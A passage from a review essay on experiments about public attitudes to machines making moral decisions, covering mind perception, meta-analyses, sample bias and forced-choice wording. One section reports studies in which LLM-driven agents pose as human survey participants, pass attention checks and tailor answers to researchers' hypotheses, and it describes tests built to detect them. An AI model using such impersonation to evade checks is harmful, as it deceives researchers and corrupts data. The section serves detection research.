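Bigman and Gray's explanation is that people think moral decisions require a complete mind. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds distinguish agency, the capacity to think and plan, from experience, the capacity to feel. Participants gave the machines some agency and almost no experience. Bigman and Gray then used mediation analysis, which splits the effect of an experimental change into a part that runs through some measured belief and a part that does not:

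$$\text{gap} = \text{part through agency} + \text{part through experience} + \text{remainder}$$

In the parole study, the gap was 1.60 points on the five-point scale, of which 0.78 went through perceived agency, 0.18 through perceived experience and 0.64 through neither. In Study 4, the gap was 1.28, with 0.20 through agency, 0.86 through experience and 0.22 through neither. Agency thus accounts for about half of the gap in the parole study and about a sixth in Study 4. In Study 6, the part through experience was not statistically significant. Perceived mind is related to the aversion in all of these studies, but they differ on whether agency or experience matters.

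The studies randomly assigned participants to read about a human or a machine, but not to hold particular beliefs about its mind, so the analysis can't establish whether those beliefs caused the moral judgments or the reverse. In Studies 3 to 6, participants rated permissibility first and mind afterwards, and someone who has just objected to a machine may rate its mind lower to match. Study 5 gives some reason to suspect this. Participants credited the decision maker with more mind when the missile strike succeeded (2.89) than when it failed (2.56), although the description of the decision maker was the same. Part of that difference may be a fair inference, since a successful strike suggests better planning.

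Ratings of machines' experience are also nearly constant, averaging between 1.08 and 1.26 on a scale that starts at 1. Since almost everyone gives machines the lowest score, the measure records little more than which story the person read.

Study 8 is the best test of the explanation because it changed the supposed cause. Participants heard a recording of HealthComp, either in a flat voice that disclaimed any emotion or in an expressive voice that claimed to have feelings. The expressive voice raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95. Permissibility rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.14 to 0.42. Bigman and Gray suggest that an emotional machine also unnerves people, which would cancel the benefit. That may be right, but they added the idea to explain a result that went against the theory. Study 8 was still a weak test, because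 even the expressive machine, at 1.95 out of 5, seemed to feel very little.

### Advice, end-of-life care and compliance

Myers and Everett studied moral advice from AI rather than moral decisions made by it. In their first two studies, with 1,008 and 1,030 people in the United Kingdom, participants read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a group in hiding. They then read an adviser's recommendation and the reason for it, which were the same whether the adviser was presented as a human expert or an AI. Participants trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and would blame a person more for following it. The gap in trust, calculated from the test statistics, was about 0.4 standard deviations, a quarter of the size of Bigman and Gray's driving effect.

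The gap between human and AI advisers remained even when participants agreed with the AI. Participants who agreed with a human adviser tended to expect to agree again on another problem, but those who agreed with the AI expected this less. They were also more surprised when the AI gave non-utilitarian advice. In the last study, 377 people saw the answers of four unnamed advisers and guessed which was most likely an AI, and 48.5 percent picked the one who always favoured sacrificing one person for the greater number. People may therefore expect a machine to be utilitarian without thinking that it should be. In most of the dilemmas, participants trusted utilitarian advisers less, whether human or AI.

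The gap in trust may depend on people having little other information about the decision maker. A review by Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, found no significant difference between trust in human partners and trust in artificial partners that performed equally well. Few of the interactions it covered involved a dilemma about killing.

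The clearest limit on people's aversion to machines making moral decisions comes from end-of-life care. In eight experiments published in *Cognition* in 2025, with 5,837 participants in total, people approved less of withdrawing life support when an AI doctor made the decision than when a human doctor did. The result was the same whether the AI made the decision or only recommended it. But the gap disappeared when the doctor kept life support on, and in cases of active euthanasia, such as a lethal injection or removing a respirator at the patient's demand.

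People seem to object to an AI that chooses death for someone who has not asked for it, rather than to machines making life-and-death decisions in general. A general objection should appear in all these cases, since keeping a patient alive is also a decision. The narrower objection also fits Bigman and Gray's results, because their machines always took the risky step of operating or firing. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* draws a similar conclusion from research on nurses, where people accept forced medication from a human but not from a machine, yet allow both to disobey an order that would violate a patient's autonomy. The end-of-life experiments also suggest different reasons for the gap, which came partly from people seeing the AI as less competent and less able to explain itself. Engineers could do more about those two problems than about an inability to feel.

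People can even prefer an AI to a human when somebody else has already settled the moral question. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) asked people about companies that assign either an AI or a human executive to check that their products meet ethical standards. Participants were more willing to buy from the company with the AI. The difference was small for athletic shoes (d = 0.26), somewhat larger for T-shirts (0.32) and milk (0.42), and largest for a bank (0.73). The bank measure also included items adapted from Bigman and Gray about whether the arrangement was appropriate.

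In these scenarios, participants read that the firm paid its executives according to profit, so they were comparing an AI with a person who had a financial reason to cheat. In the bank study, they suspected the human of ulterior motives much more than the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues then tried to remove the AI's advantage by telling some participants that the checker, human or AI, had previously put money before ethics. The advantage stayed the same, so this test did not support the proposed mechanism.

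Their fifth study, which they preregistered, asked participants whether a human or an AI would be more ethical in each of two roles, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average was 46.9 for enforcing existing labour standards and 34.5 for deciding what the standards should be. The second figure clearly favours the human, but the first is only about one standard error below the midpoint, so it shows no clear preference on average. Opinion was also divided, since the standard deviation of 38 is larger than it would be if answers were spread evenly along the scale. People were more open to an AI that enforces rules than to one that makes them, but the preference for AI in the first four studies did not reappear when participants compared humans and AI directly.

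The question people are asked also affects whether they think of the objection. When Nyilasy and colleagues asked participants to explain their answers about who should set the standards, 52 percent said that moral matters need a human touch. Few people raised that objection in Chen and Xie's coal mine experiment, where the question was what the robot should do.

### When nobody knows the author

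Myers and Everett varied the label on identical advice. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) instead compared different texts without labels. They showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why some act was or was not wrong, for example robbing a passer-by at gunpoint for drug money. Undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course had written one passage in each pair, and GPT-4, then the most powerful model behind ChatGPT, the other. Participants did not know that a computer was involved. They rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness.

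Aharoni and colleagues then told participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair. Participants identified that passage more often than they would have by guessing, possibly because it was better written.

The comparison was not entirely even. The researchers chose the best of the students' answers and took GPT-4's without selection, which favoured the students, but GPT-4's passages were longer on average (405 characters against 324). The students were also beginners, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer GPT-4 to a judge or a hospital ethicist. Explaining why robbery is wrong is also different from making a decision that affects someone. The experiment does make it less plausible that people's aversion comes from disliking the content of machines' answers about morality. Together with Myers and Everett's result, it suggests that much of the distrust comes from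 knowing that the source is a machine.

### What an average of 440 effects conceals

Several recent meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies, measure how people respond to AI in general. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, combined 440 effects from 76,142 people. The average d was −0.21, with a narrow confidence interval of −0.29 to −0.14, where a negative number means a less favourable response to the AI than to a human. On average, then, people were mildly averse to AI, but rather few of the individual studies found mild aversion.

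The reason is heterogeneity, the variation in the true effect from study to study beyond sampling error. It accounts for about 96 percent of the variation among the results, as estimated by a statistic called I², and the other 4 percent is chance in who took part. The true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.50, more than twice the average effect. The standard deviation measures how far apart the true effects are, which I² doesn't do because it is a proportion.

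From this one can calculate a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, comparable study is expected to fall. The calculation adds the spread of true effects (0.50) to the uncertainty about their average (0.04):

$$-0.21 \pm 1.97 \times \sqrt{0.50^2 + 0.04^2} \approx -1.20 \text{ to } 0.78$$

A new study might find a strong aversion or a strong preference for AI. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the share of them above zero is

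$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{0.21}{0.50}\right) = 1 - \Phi(0.42) \approx 0.34$$

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. In about a third of comparable situations, then, people would respond *better* to the AI. Bigman and Gray's driving and parole effects, at about −1.6 on this scale, fall outside the interval altogether, so they are poor guides to how people respond to AI in general.

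Some of the variation depends on whom the AI is compared with and how much autonomy it has. People were averse to AI when it was compared with human experts (−0.27) but not when it was compared with non-experts (0.01). Bigman and Gray mostly compared machines with experts, including a doctor, a colonel and a parole committee, so some of the aversion they found may be respect for expertise. However, one of their largest gaps came from the driving study, which used an ordinary driver. Zehnle and colleagues also found clear aversion to AI with extensive autonomy (−0.28) and almost none when its autonomy was limited (−0.05). This is consistent with the finding that 64 people wanted Dr. Jones to consult HealthComp, but harder to reconcile with the end-of-life experiments, where limiting the AI to a recommendation did not help.

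*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Qin and colleagues, sorted 442 effects from 82,078 people by type of task. People prefer the AI on average when they see it as more capable than humans and see no need to tailor the decision to the individual (d = 0.27). Otherwise, they prefer the human (d = −0.50). This explains some of the conflict between studies, but much remains. Among the tasks where people prefer the AI on average, the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.31 with eight outliers removed, which implies that people would prefer the human in about one case in five.

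In the supplement to this meta-analysis, thirteen coders rated how much each of 93 decision contexts involved emotions. If the missing-mind explanation is right and people reject machines because machines can't feel, emotional tasks should provoke more aversion. Where AI seemed more capable than humans, Qin and colleagues found averages of 0.18 for emotional tasks and 0.07 for unemotional ones. Where it did not, the averages were −0.50 and −0.53. The averages varied greatly with perceived capability but barely with emotion. Most of these tasks were not moral decisions, so this is only indirect evidence against the explanation.

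### Do bodies make it worse?

The two meta-analyses seem to contradict each other about physical robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots, with an average of −0.83, compared with about −0.2 for algorithms, assistants and other systems. Qin and colleagues report that appreciation of AI is stronger for tangible robots than for intangible algorithms.

Differences in coding could produce much of this. Zehnle and colleagues used four labels, and only 13 of their 440 effects were labeled "robot". The true effects vary so much that a few unusual experiments could shift the average of those 13 considerably. Qin and colleagues used two categories, tangible and intangible. A self-driving car could count as tangible under their scheme and as a "system" under Zehnle and colleagues' scheme. Qin and colleagues also included experiments on robots that bring food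 or serve guests in restaurants and hotels, which people may welcome more than robots that make decisions about them.

The two claims may concern different comparisons. In Qin and colleagues' framework, appreciation arises only for tasks at which AI seems more capable and personal treatment seems unnecessary. People could especially welcome robots for those tasks and still respond worse to robots than to software on average. Neither result is a sound basis for predicting how people would respond to a robot that makes moral decisions.

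### How little of the pool is moral

Most of the pooled experiments do not involve moral dilemmas. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, 38 percent of the effects come from operations and management and 18 percent from entertainment and lifestyle. There is no category for moral decisions. The nearest domains, transportation (−0.80, 7 effects) and law and public safety (−0.45, 28 effects), show more aversion than average, but they contribute few effects. Healthcare, at −0.19, is close to the overall average. The average was somewhat more negative for tasks with serious consequences than for tasks with minor ones (−0.28 against −0.17), but chance could explain the difference.

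Judging by their titles, only about five of the 83 articles in Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis concern moral decisions or behaviour, including Bigman and Gray's. The others cover topics such as jobs, news, investments and medical diagnosis. Qin and colleagues did not test whether results differed between moral decisions and other kinds.

The same limit applies to Qin and colleagues' tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to leave weak results unpublished. Such bias usually shows up as larger effects in smaller studies. They tested each type of task separately. For tasks at which AI seems less capable and people want individual treatment, which plausibly include many moral decisions, the tests suggested possible bias, and published studies showed more aversion than unpublished ones. Yet the results that appeared to be missing were large ones, the opposite of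 what hiding weak results would produce. For tasks at which AI seems capable but people still want individual treatment, published studies showed less aversion than unpublished ones. These patterns are hard to explain by one consistent bias, and the tests don't show whether the literature on moral decisions in particular is biased.

### Has the aversion faded?

Responses to AI have become less negative in newer studies. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average was −0.42 for work published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for work published since 2020. Judgments of AI's competence and performance changed most, reaching an average of 0.02 since 2020. Feelings about AI (−0.17) and behaviour towards it (−0.19) were still slightly negative. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) also found a small and decreasing reluctance to accept AI, based on 287 effects from more than 119,000 people.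 Many of its experiments are probably also in Zehnle and colleagues' data.

These comparisons are between older and newer studies that asked different people about different tasks, so a change in what researchers studied could look like a change in opinion. The newest publication in Zehnle and colleagues' data is from 2023, when many people had only just started using chatbots. In the experiments on moral advice and on withdrawing life support, both published in 2025, people still preferred the human.

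## Are the samples large enough and made up of the right people?

Most of the vignette experiments described so far had a few hundred participants, while the Moral Machine had 2.3 million. The problem with the small experiments is mainly sampling error, which is due to chance in who happens to answer and shrinks as more people take part. The Moral Machine has almost no sampling error, but it is biased because its participants differ systematically from the people whose views the researchers want to know. Adding more participants of the same kind would not reduce this bias.

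### What a few hundred people can detect

Researchers can calculate in advance how many people an experiment needs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.2 between two groups, they need

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{2 \times 7.85}{0.2^2} \approx 393$$

people in each group. The 1.96 is the number of standard errors an estimate must reach to count as significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that gives an 80 percent chance of reaching it.

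A d of 0.2 is a realistic target because the average of the 440 effects that Zehnle and colleagues pooled was 0.21 in size. Several of the best-known experiments had far fewer than 393 people per version.

| Experiment | People per version | Smallest d detectable with 80% power | Chance of detecting a d of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart and Kneer, groundwater | 43 | 0.60 | 15% |
| Zhang, Wu and colleagues, trolley | 49 | 0.57 | 17% |
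| Bigman and Gray, driving | 121 | 0.36 | 34% |
| Chen and Xie, coal mine | 250 | 0.25 | 61% |

The table compares two versions on a rating scale, so it is only a rough guide to Chen and Xie's yes-or-no answers. Stuart and Kneer could also pool several versions, which gave them about 171 people for each type of agent. The smaller figure still applies to their findings about single versions, such as the drop in blame for a robot that knew about the pollution.

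Small studies can greatly overstate effects. With 49 people per version, a difference is significant only if the observed effect size, d, is at least 0.40. If the true d is 0.2, every significant result in the right direction is at least twice the true effect.

The effect in Bigman and Gray's driving study is large enough (d = 1.6) to detect with fewer than ten people per group, so their sample size is no reason to doubt the result.

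Interactions, which are differences between differences, such as the coal mine asymmetry, are much harder to detect than single differences. Suppose that the gap in blame between a robot and a human is 0.25 standard deviations when the agent refrains and 0.15 when it acts. Detecting the average gap of 0.2 takes 786 people in total. Detecting the difference between 0.25 and 0.15 takes about 12,600, or sixteen times as many. The sample must be four times as large because the comparison uses four averages, each based on a quarter of the sample, and four times as large again because the difference of 0.1 is half the average gap. Detecting the interaction takes no more people than the simple comparison only when the gap reverses completely, for example from 0.2 in one direction to 0.2 in the other.

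None of the coal mine experiments described earlier had close to 12,600 participants. They could detect a large asymmetry, but they had little chance of showing whether the size of a modest one depends on the wording or the type of robot. The number of scenarios is a second sample size with its own limits, and recruiting more participants doesn't increase it.

### Who played the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine used a convenience sample, meaning people who happened to be available or volunteered. Awad and colleagues know the background of only some of them. Four months after the launch, they added an optional survey on age, gender, income, education, politics and religion, which 492,921 people answered, about a fifth of all visitors. About 70 percent of these respondents were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

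Awad and colleagues first checked whether these characteristics mattered. Men were about 6 percentage points less likely than women to spare female characters, so rebalancing the sample from 70 percent men to 50 percent would change the share of choices sparing female characters by only about one percentage point. More religious people were more likely to spare humans over pets. No characteristic reversed any of the nine preferences.

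People who answered the survey made similar choices to visitors in general. The results were also similar when only each visitor's first complete session was counted, so a few enthusiasts who kept playing did not produce them.

For the United States, Awad and colleagues also used post-stratification, which gives more weight to groups that are underrepresented in the sample. They sorted American respondents into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education, and compared each cell's share of the sample with census data. For example, if young, low-earning male graduates made up 5 percent of players but 1 percent of the population, each would count as a fifth of a person. Twenty cells had no players, but they held less than 4 percent of the population. After the reweighting, only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much, and the five strongest preferences kept their order.

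This is good evidence that the shortage of women and older people did not produce the main American results. But reweighting assumes that people who played resemble people of the same sex, age, income and education who did not. For example, a 60-year-old woman who seeks out a game about driverless cars has to represent similar women who had never heard of it. Awad and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and census data can't test it because the census doesn't record interest in driverless cars or moral puzzles. They also made the adjustment for only one of the 130 countries they compared, so the worldwide figures still reflect how many people happened to visit from each country.

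Awad and colleagues' second defence is that their visitors resemble the tech-savvy people most likely to buy self-driving cars first. Such a sample could help a carmaker forecast early sales, but it is less useful to a legislator, because a self-driving car can also hit people who have no interest in the technology. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the data as "the final word on societal preferences".

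### How 2.3 million volunteers can be worth 18 people

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much damage self-selection does. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the difference between a sample's average answer and the population's:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here *f* is the fraction of the population that takes part, *σ* is the standard deviation of answers across the population, and *ρ* is the correlation, across the population, between taking part (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the answer a person would give. If people with different opinions are equally likely to take part, *ρ* is zero. Random sampling keeps *ρ* extremely close to zero, which is why a small random sample works. Nothing keeps *ρ* small when people choose for themselves whether to take part.

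Meng used this to calculate an effective sample size, the size of the random sample that would have the same typical error:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

Suppose that 2.3 million volunteers represent 5 billion people, roughly the world's adults, and that *ρ* is 0.005. Then *f* is 0.00046, and

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{0.00046}{0.99954} \times \frac{1}{0.005^2} \approx 18$$

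The volunteers' answers are about as informative as those of 18 people chosen at random. On a question that divides the population evenly, their average would be wrong by about 12 percentage points, but a researcher who ignored the self-selection would report a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for this tendency of larger datasets to make researchers more confident in wrong estimates.

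The value of 0.005 comes from Meng's study of the 2016 American election, in which Trump voters were slightly less likely than others to report their preference in a large survey. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, which is also about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

But the same correlation corresponds to very different behaviour in the two populations. On an evenly divided question, a *ρ* of 0.005 among American voters means that people on one side were about 10 percent more likely to respond. Among 5 billion people, where taking part is much rarer, it means about 60 percent more likely. The figure of 18 therefore depends on assuming rather strong self-selection. If people on one side were only 10 percent more likely to play the Moral Machine, *ρ* would be about 0.001, and the 2.3 million players would be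 as informative as a random sample of about 440, which is a respectable size for a survey but a tiny fraction of the apparent sample.

Nobody knows the true value of *ρ* here. Researchers can't estimate it from a sample alone, because the sample includes only people who took part. Meng could estimate it for the election because the votes were eventually counted, but there is no such count of opinions about whom a car should spare.

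Self-selection is an unlikely explanation for the direction of the strongest preferences, but it could easily account for the weakest. Visitors spared the younger group in 74.5 percent of the age dilemmas. If the world were evenly divided and each person always chose the same way, people who spare the young would have to be almost three times as likely to play as people who spare the old to produce that result. Visitors preferred staying on course in about 53 percent of choices. Under the same assumptions, people who prefer it would need to be only 13 percent more likely to play.

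### A representative survey in Sweden

*Should it stay, or swerve?* provides a more direct check, with a smaller and better sample. Habla, Kataria and colleagues surveyed members of a Swedish research panel in spring 2017, while the Moral Machine was still new. They invited 2,500 people, stratified by sex, age and education, and analysed 12,815 decisions from the 1,317 who made at least one.

In the story, a boulder falls in front of a self-driving car. If the car continues, it hits the boulder and its passengers die. If it swerves, it kills the pedestrians on a crossing in the other lane. Each respondent made ten choices as an impartial observer, with one to five people on each side. Habla and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one of three versions, in which the pedestrians were adults, adults crossing against a red light, or ten-year-old children. The passengers were always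 adults.

| Pedestrians | Choices that spared the pedestrians | Choices that saved the larger group | People who always saved the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 78% | 67% | 24% |
| Adults crossing on red | 61% | 66% | 23% |
| Children | 89% | 64% | 13% |

The last two columns leave out choices with equal numbers on each side.

Like the Moral Machine's visitors, the Swedish respondents tended to save the larger group, gave more protection to children, and gave less to people crossing illegally. These were among the four strongest preferences in the Moral Machine, and finding them in a balanced national sample makes it much less likely that they are peculiar to people who play online games about driverless cars.

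The Moral Machine found only a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, while respondents in the Swedish survey spared adult pedestrians in 78 percent of choices. This difference may come from the scenarios rather than the samples. In the Swedish survey, sparing the pedestrians always meant staying on course, so the 78 percent combines a preference for pedestrians with a preference for staying on course. The Moral Machine varied these two factors separately.

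Habla and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how people weighed passengers' lives against pedestrians' lives. When the pedestrians were adults crossing properly, one additional passenger counted for about as much as one additional pedestrian, but respondents also had a strong aversion to killing any pedestrian at all. With one pedestrian on the road, the average respondent wanted the car to swerve only if it carried about four passengers. That number fell to about two when the pedestrian was jaywalking and rose to six when the pedestrian was a child, though the six is an extrapolation because no car in the survey carried more than five.

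The results also show that the share of choices favoring an option can differ widely from the share of people who always choose it. About two-thirds of choices saved the larger group, but only 20 percent of respondents saved it whenever they could. A regulator who read the first figure as public support for always saving the greatest number would greatly overestimate that support.

Nearly half of the people invited to take part in the Swedish survey are missing from the analysis, and panel members may differ from people who never join panels. The respondents' average age was almost exactly that of Swedish adults, but they were somewhat better educated and reported higher incomes. Still, their choice to take part had little to do with the subject, because the questions about cars were part of a survey wave with four other studies and 26 general questions. Everyone who visited the Moral Machine,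 by contrast, had chosen a site about machines and morality.

### What paid panels can and cannot provide

Most of the vignette experiments used paid online platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Some researchers, including Chen and Xie, set quotas. A quota guarantees the right number of older women, for example, but only from among those who answer questionnaires for money. Using quotas, like post-stratification, therefore requires assuming that within each group the people who take part resemble those who don't.

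An unrepresentative sample matters less for an experiment than for an opinion poll. If the platform's users are unusually comfortable with technology, they may approve more of both the repairman and the robot, which would make both averages too high. Random assignment still gives a fair estimate of the difference between the two among the people who took part. That difference misleads about the wider public only if the platform's users respond differently from other people when a robot replaces the repairman. Paid panels are therefore better for testing whether a detail of a story changes people's judgments than for estimating what percentage of the public holds a view.

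Careless participants are a more ordinary problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes the researcher Justin Sulik's estimate that 5 to 10 percent of online data is likely to be junk, depending on the platform. If 10 percent of participants ignore the story, the measured gap between how people judge humans and machines shrinks by about a tenth, and the experimenter needs about a quarter more participants to detect it. Such carelessness hides real effects more often than it creates false ones.

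Dishonest participants can distort results in other ways too. Leib Litman, who co-founded the recruitment company CloudResearch, and colleagues investigated Mechanical Turk accounts with a record of poor answers between 2018 and 2023. Many of the answers looked automated, but video interviews confirmed that suspected bots were people. When the researchers showed the account holders pictures of objects such as an eggplant, 96 percent gave the Indian English name. The account holders also tended to answer yes more often than no, which in a moral vignette would raise the share of people who seem to find an act permissible.

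Litman also found people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker accounts on Facebook. Someone with several accounts can enter the same study more than once. Even honest workers may have already seen the coal mine dilemma or a trolley problem in another laboratory's study, and researchers can't easily tell who has.

### Can a language model take the survey?

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that a program can pass as a human participant in online surveys. Westwood built the program around OpenAI's o4-mini model, with a prompt of about 500 words. It took on an age, income and education for each survey, remembered its earlier answers, and typed one key at a time with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks. On a question where humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first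 digits of pi, it typed 17 every time.

Westwood found that the program could read a vignette and answer comprehension questions about it, so a comprehension check like Bigman and Gray's would not catch it. The program could also infer what the researcher hoped to find and produce answers to match. If many of the participants in a replication were programs like this, the replication might succeed only because their answers had been fitted to the hypothesis.

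Chatbot-generated answers don't affect the earliest studies. Malle and Scheutz, and Bigman and Gray, collected their responses years before ChatGPT existed, when the main concerns were careless participants and crude scripts. The risk is greater for recent experiments and for new repeats of the older ones on the same platforms.

Defenders of online panels reply that Westwood did not show that such programs are common. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that Westwood's program completed surveys it had been given. To earn money on a managed panel, it would also have to open an account, pass identity and device checks, and build a believable history without being noticed. They add that Westwood has not released the code, so others cannot test the result. Litman also argues that getting through a managed panel is much harder than completing a survey. One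 co-author of the reply works for the recruitment company Prolific and another used to advise it, but the argument is still sound.

The available counts partly support the defence. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested twelve detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that humans rarely failed and AI agents often failed. Only 2.4 percent of the verified humans failed at least one of these five. On seven online platforms, the rate ranged from 6.0 percent on Prolific to 41.0 percent on Mechanical Turk, with 10.8 percent on CloudResearch's Connect and 19.6 percent on Qualtrics. Some of these failures may come from people who looked up answers or pasted in text, rather than from AI agents.

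A study funded by Prolific found lower rates, but Mechanical Turk again stood out. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the study's researchers flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, and 16 percent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were so poor that they probably came from old-fashioned scripts, since chatbots did better than humans on the same survey. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not made its detection tool available to outside researchers. The low rate for Prolific is more believable because it agrees with the findings of Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, who were not working for the company.

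A very capable agent could still escape detection. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues had an expert with full knowledge of their tests build one, and it was never caught. But it cost $6.23 per survey, and each survey paid only $1. That deters people who want to make money, at least until models become cheaper, but not someone who wants to distort the results.

The study also measured how contamination affects answers about ethics. Participants rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among the verified humans. After the researchers removed the suspicious responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

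People who ask a chatbot for help are harder to count. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34.3 percent of a Prolific sample reported using AI for open-ended questions. In a pilot study in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45 percent of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, though copying alone doesn't prove that they used AI. The review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* places text-heavy tasks at the highest risk. Chen and Xie's 2025 experiment relies on written reasons to show how many people objected to a robot deciding at all, and those reasons are therefore more exposed to AI use than the yes-or-no judgments.

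## How much do the answers depend on the options offered?

The Moral Machine made visitors choose between two outcomes, so someone who thought a car should ignore a pedestrian's sex still had to pick the man or the woman. The Swedish survey also forced a choice, so its agreement with the Moral Machine doesn't address this problem. In 2020, two critics tested how people answer when a third option lets them ask for equal treatment, and the Moral Machine's researchers published a reply alongside the criticism. Later experiments suggest that answers depend on how the third option describes equal treatment, and that the wording matters much more for some traits than for others.

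### Adding a third answer

For the main study in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Bigman and Gray recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. They dropped everyone who failed an attention check, which left 2,352. Participants answered eight questions about how to program self-driving cars, one for each of the Moral Machine's attributes except species.

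Each person saw one of two versions, assigned at random. In one, 1,129 people chose between two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. In the other, 1,223 people also had a third option, impartiality, which for this question meant treating the lives of men and women equally. With two options, the answers leaned the same way as those in the Moral Machine. With three, equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more lives or fewer. On gender, 87.7 percent of people with two options chose to save women, while 97.9 percent of those with three chose equal treatment.

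These two figures are compatible. Someone who ranks equal treatment first, saving women second and saving men third will choose equal treatment if it is offered, and saving women if the only choice is between women and men. At most 2.1 percent of the second group favoured either sex, so nearly all of the 87.7 percent would presumably rather the car ignored sex, and the forced choice recorded only their second preference.

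Bigman and Gray describe their two-option results as a close match to the Moral Machine's, but the results agree only in direction, not in size. Moral Machine visitors spared the women in about 56 percent of gender dilemmas, far below the 87.7 percent in Bigman and Gray's question. Sex was the only difference between the two groups in that question, so even a faint preference could settle the answer. Moral Machine visitors could also go by the traffic signal, who was inside the car, or whether the car had to swerve.

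Bigman and Gray also imagine a version of the game that made visitors choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. They argue that the same reasoning applies to sex, age and status. This is a good argument against reading forced choices as policy preferences, but it doesn't prove that the egalitarian answers are more sincere. Bigman and Gray note that people who discriminate in practice often endorse equality when asked.

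### The missing word "kill"

The impartiality option in the first study had an obvious advantage, because it was the only one of the three that did not mention killing. A hurried reader might have thought that nobody would die. Bigman and Gray anticipated this objection and ran a second study with 843 Americans from Mechanical Turk. In its third option, the car decided whom to kill and whom to save without considering whether the person was a man or a woman.

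Most people still chose impartiality for gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and status (84.7 percent), but for legality, 53.1 percent now preferred to spare people obeying the law. The other figures come from Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), who examine the dispute in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*. Support for ignoring age fell from 77.3 percent in the first study to 61.1 percent in the second, and support for ignoring the number of victims fell from 39.7 to 17.9 percent.

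Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), emphasized these drops, calculating that the new wording had cut impartial answers by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. They also proposed, but did not test, a harsher wording, in which the car would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", and argued that it describes the same policy just as accurately.

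The wording probably matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain. The first study used Prolific samples with quotas in two countries, and the second, three months later, used a convenience sample from Mechanical Turk in one country. Bigman and Gray did not randomly assign people to the wordings, so some of the drop may come from the change in participants. The drop also varied greatly by trait. Support for ignoring gender fell by only about 5 points, so the missing word cannot explain why people wanted the car to ignore gender.

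In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two self-driving cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people and whether the car had to swerve, and the other also considered age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9 percent of the votes. This was itself a forced choice, and it bundled the personal traits together. Someone who wanted to protect children but objected to favouring the rich had to reject the second car, so the result doesn't show how people feel about age.

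### A smaller conflict than it seems

Awad and colleagues argue that visitors who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, for example by always keeping the car on course. They say that if millions of visitors had done so, age would have had no effect and ranked last of the nine attributes.

That would be true only if nearly everyone had done it. About half the visitors, more than a million people, could have ignored age and still left its AMCE (the average change in the chance of being spared) at the published 0.49, as long as the rest always spared the young. Age would still have ranked third. If every visitor always spares the young, always spares the old or ignores age, those who ignore it cancel out:

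$$\text{AMCE} = \text{share who always spare the young} - \text{share who always spare the old}$$

This formula converts the answers in Bigman and Gray's second study into the AMCEs that people with those views would have produced in the game. Where only the impartial share is known, the table gives the largest possible AMCE.

| Preference | AMCE in the Moral Machine | AMCE implied by the second study |
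|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Lawful over unlawful | 0.35 | at most 0.53 |
| High status over low | 0.35 | at most 0.15 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | at most 0.11 |
| Women over men | 0.12 | at most 0.07 |

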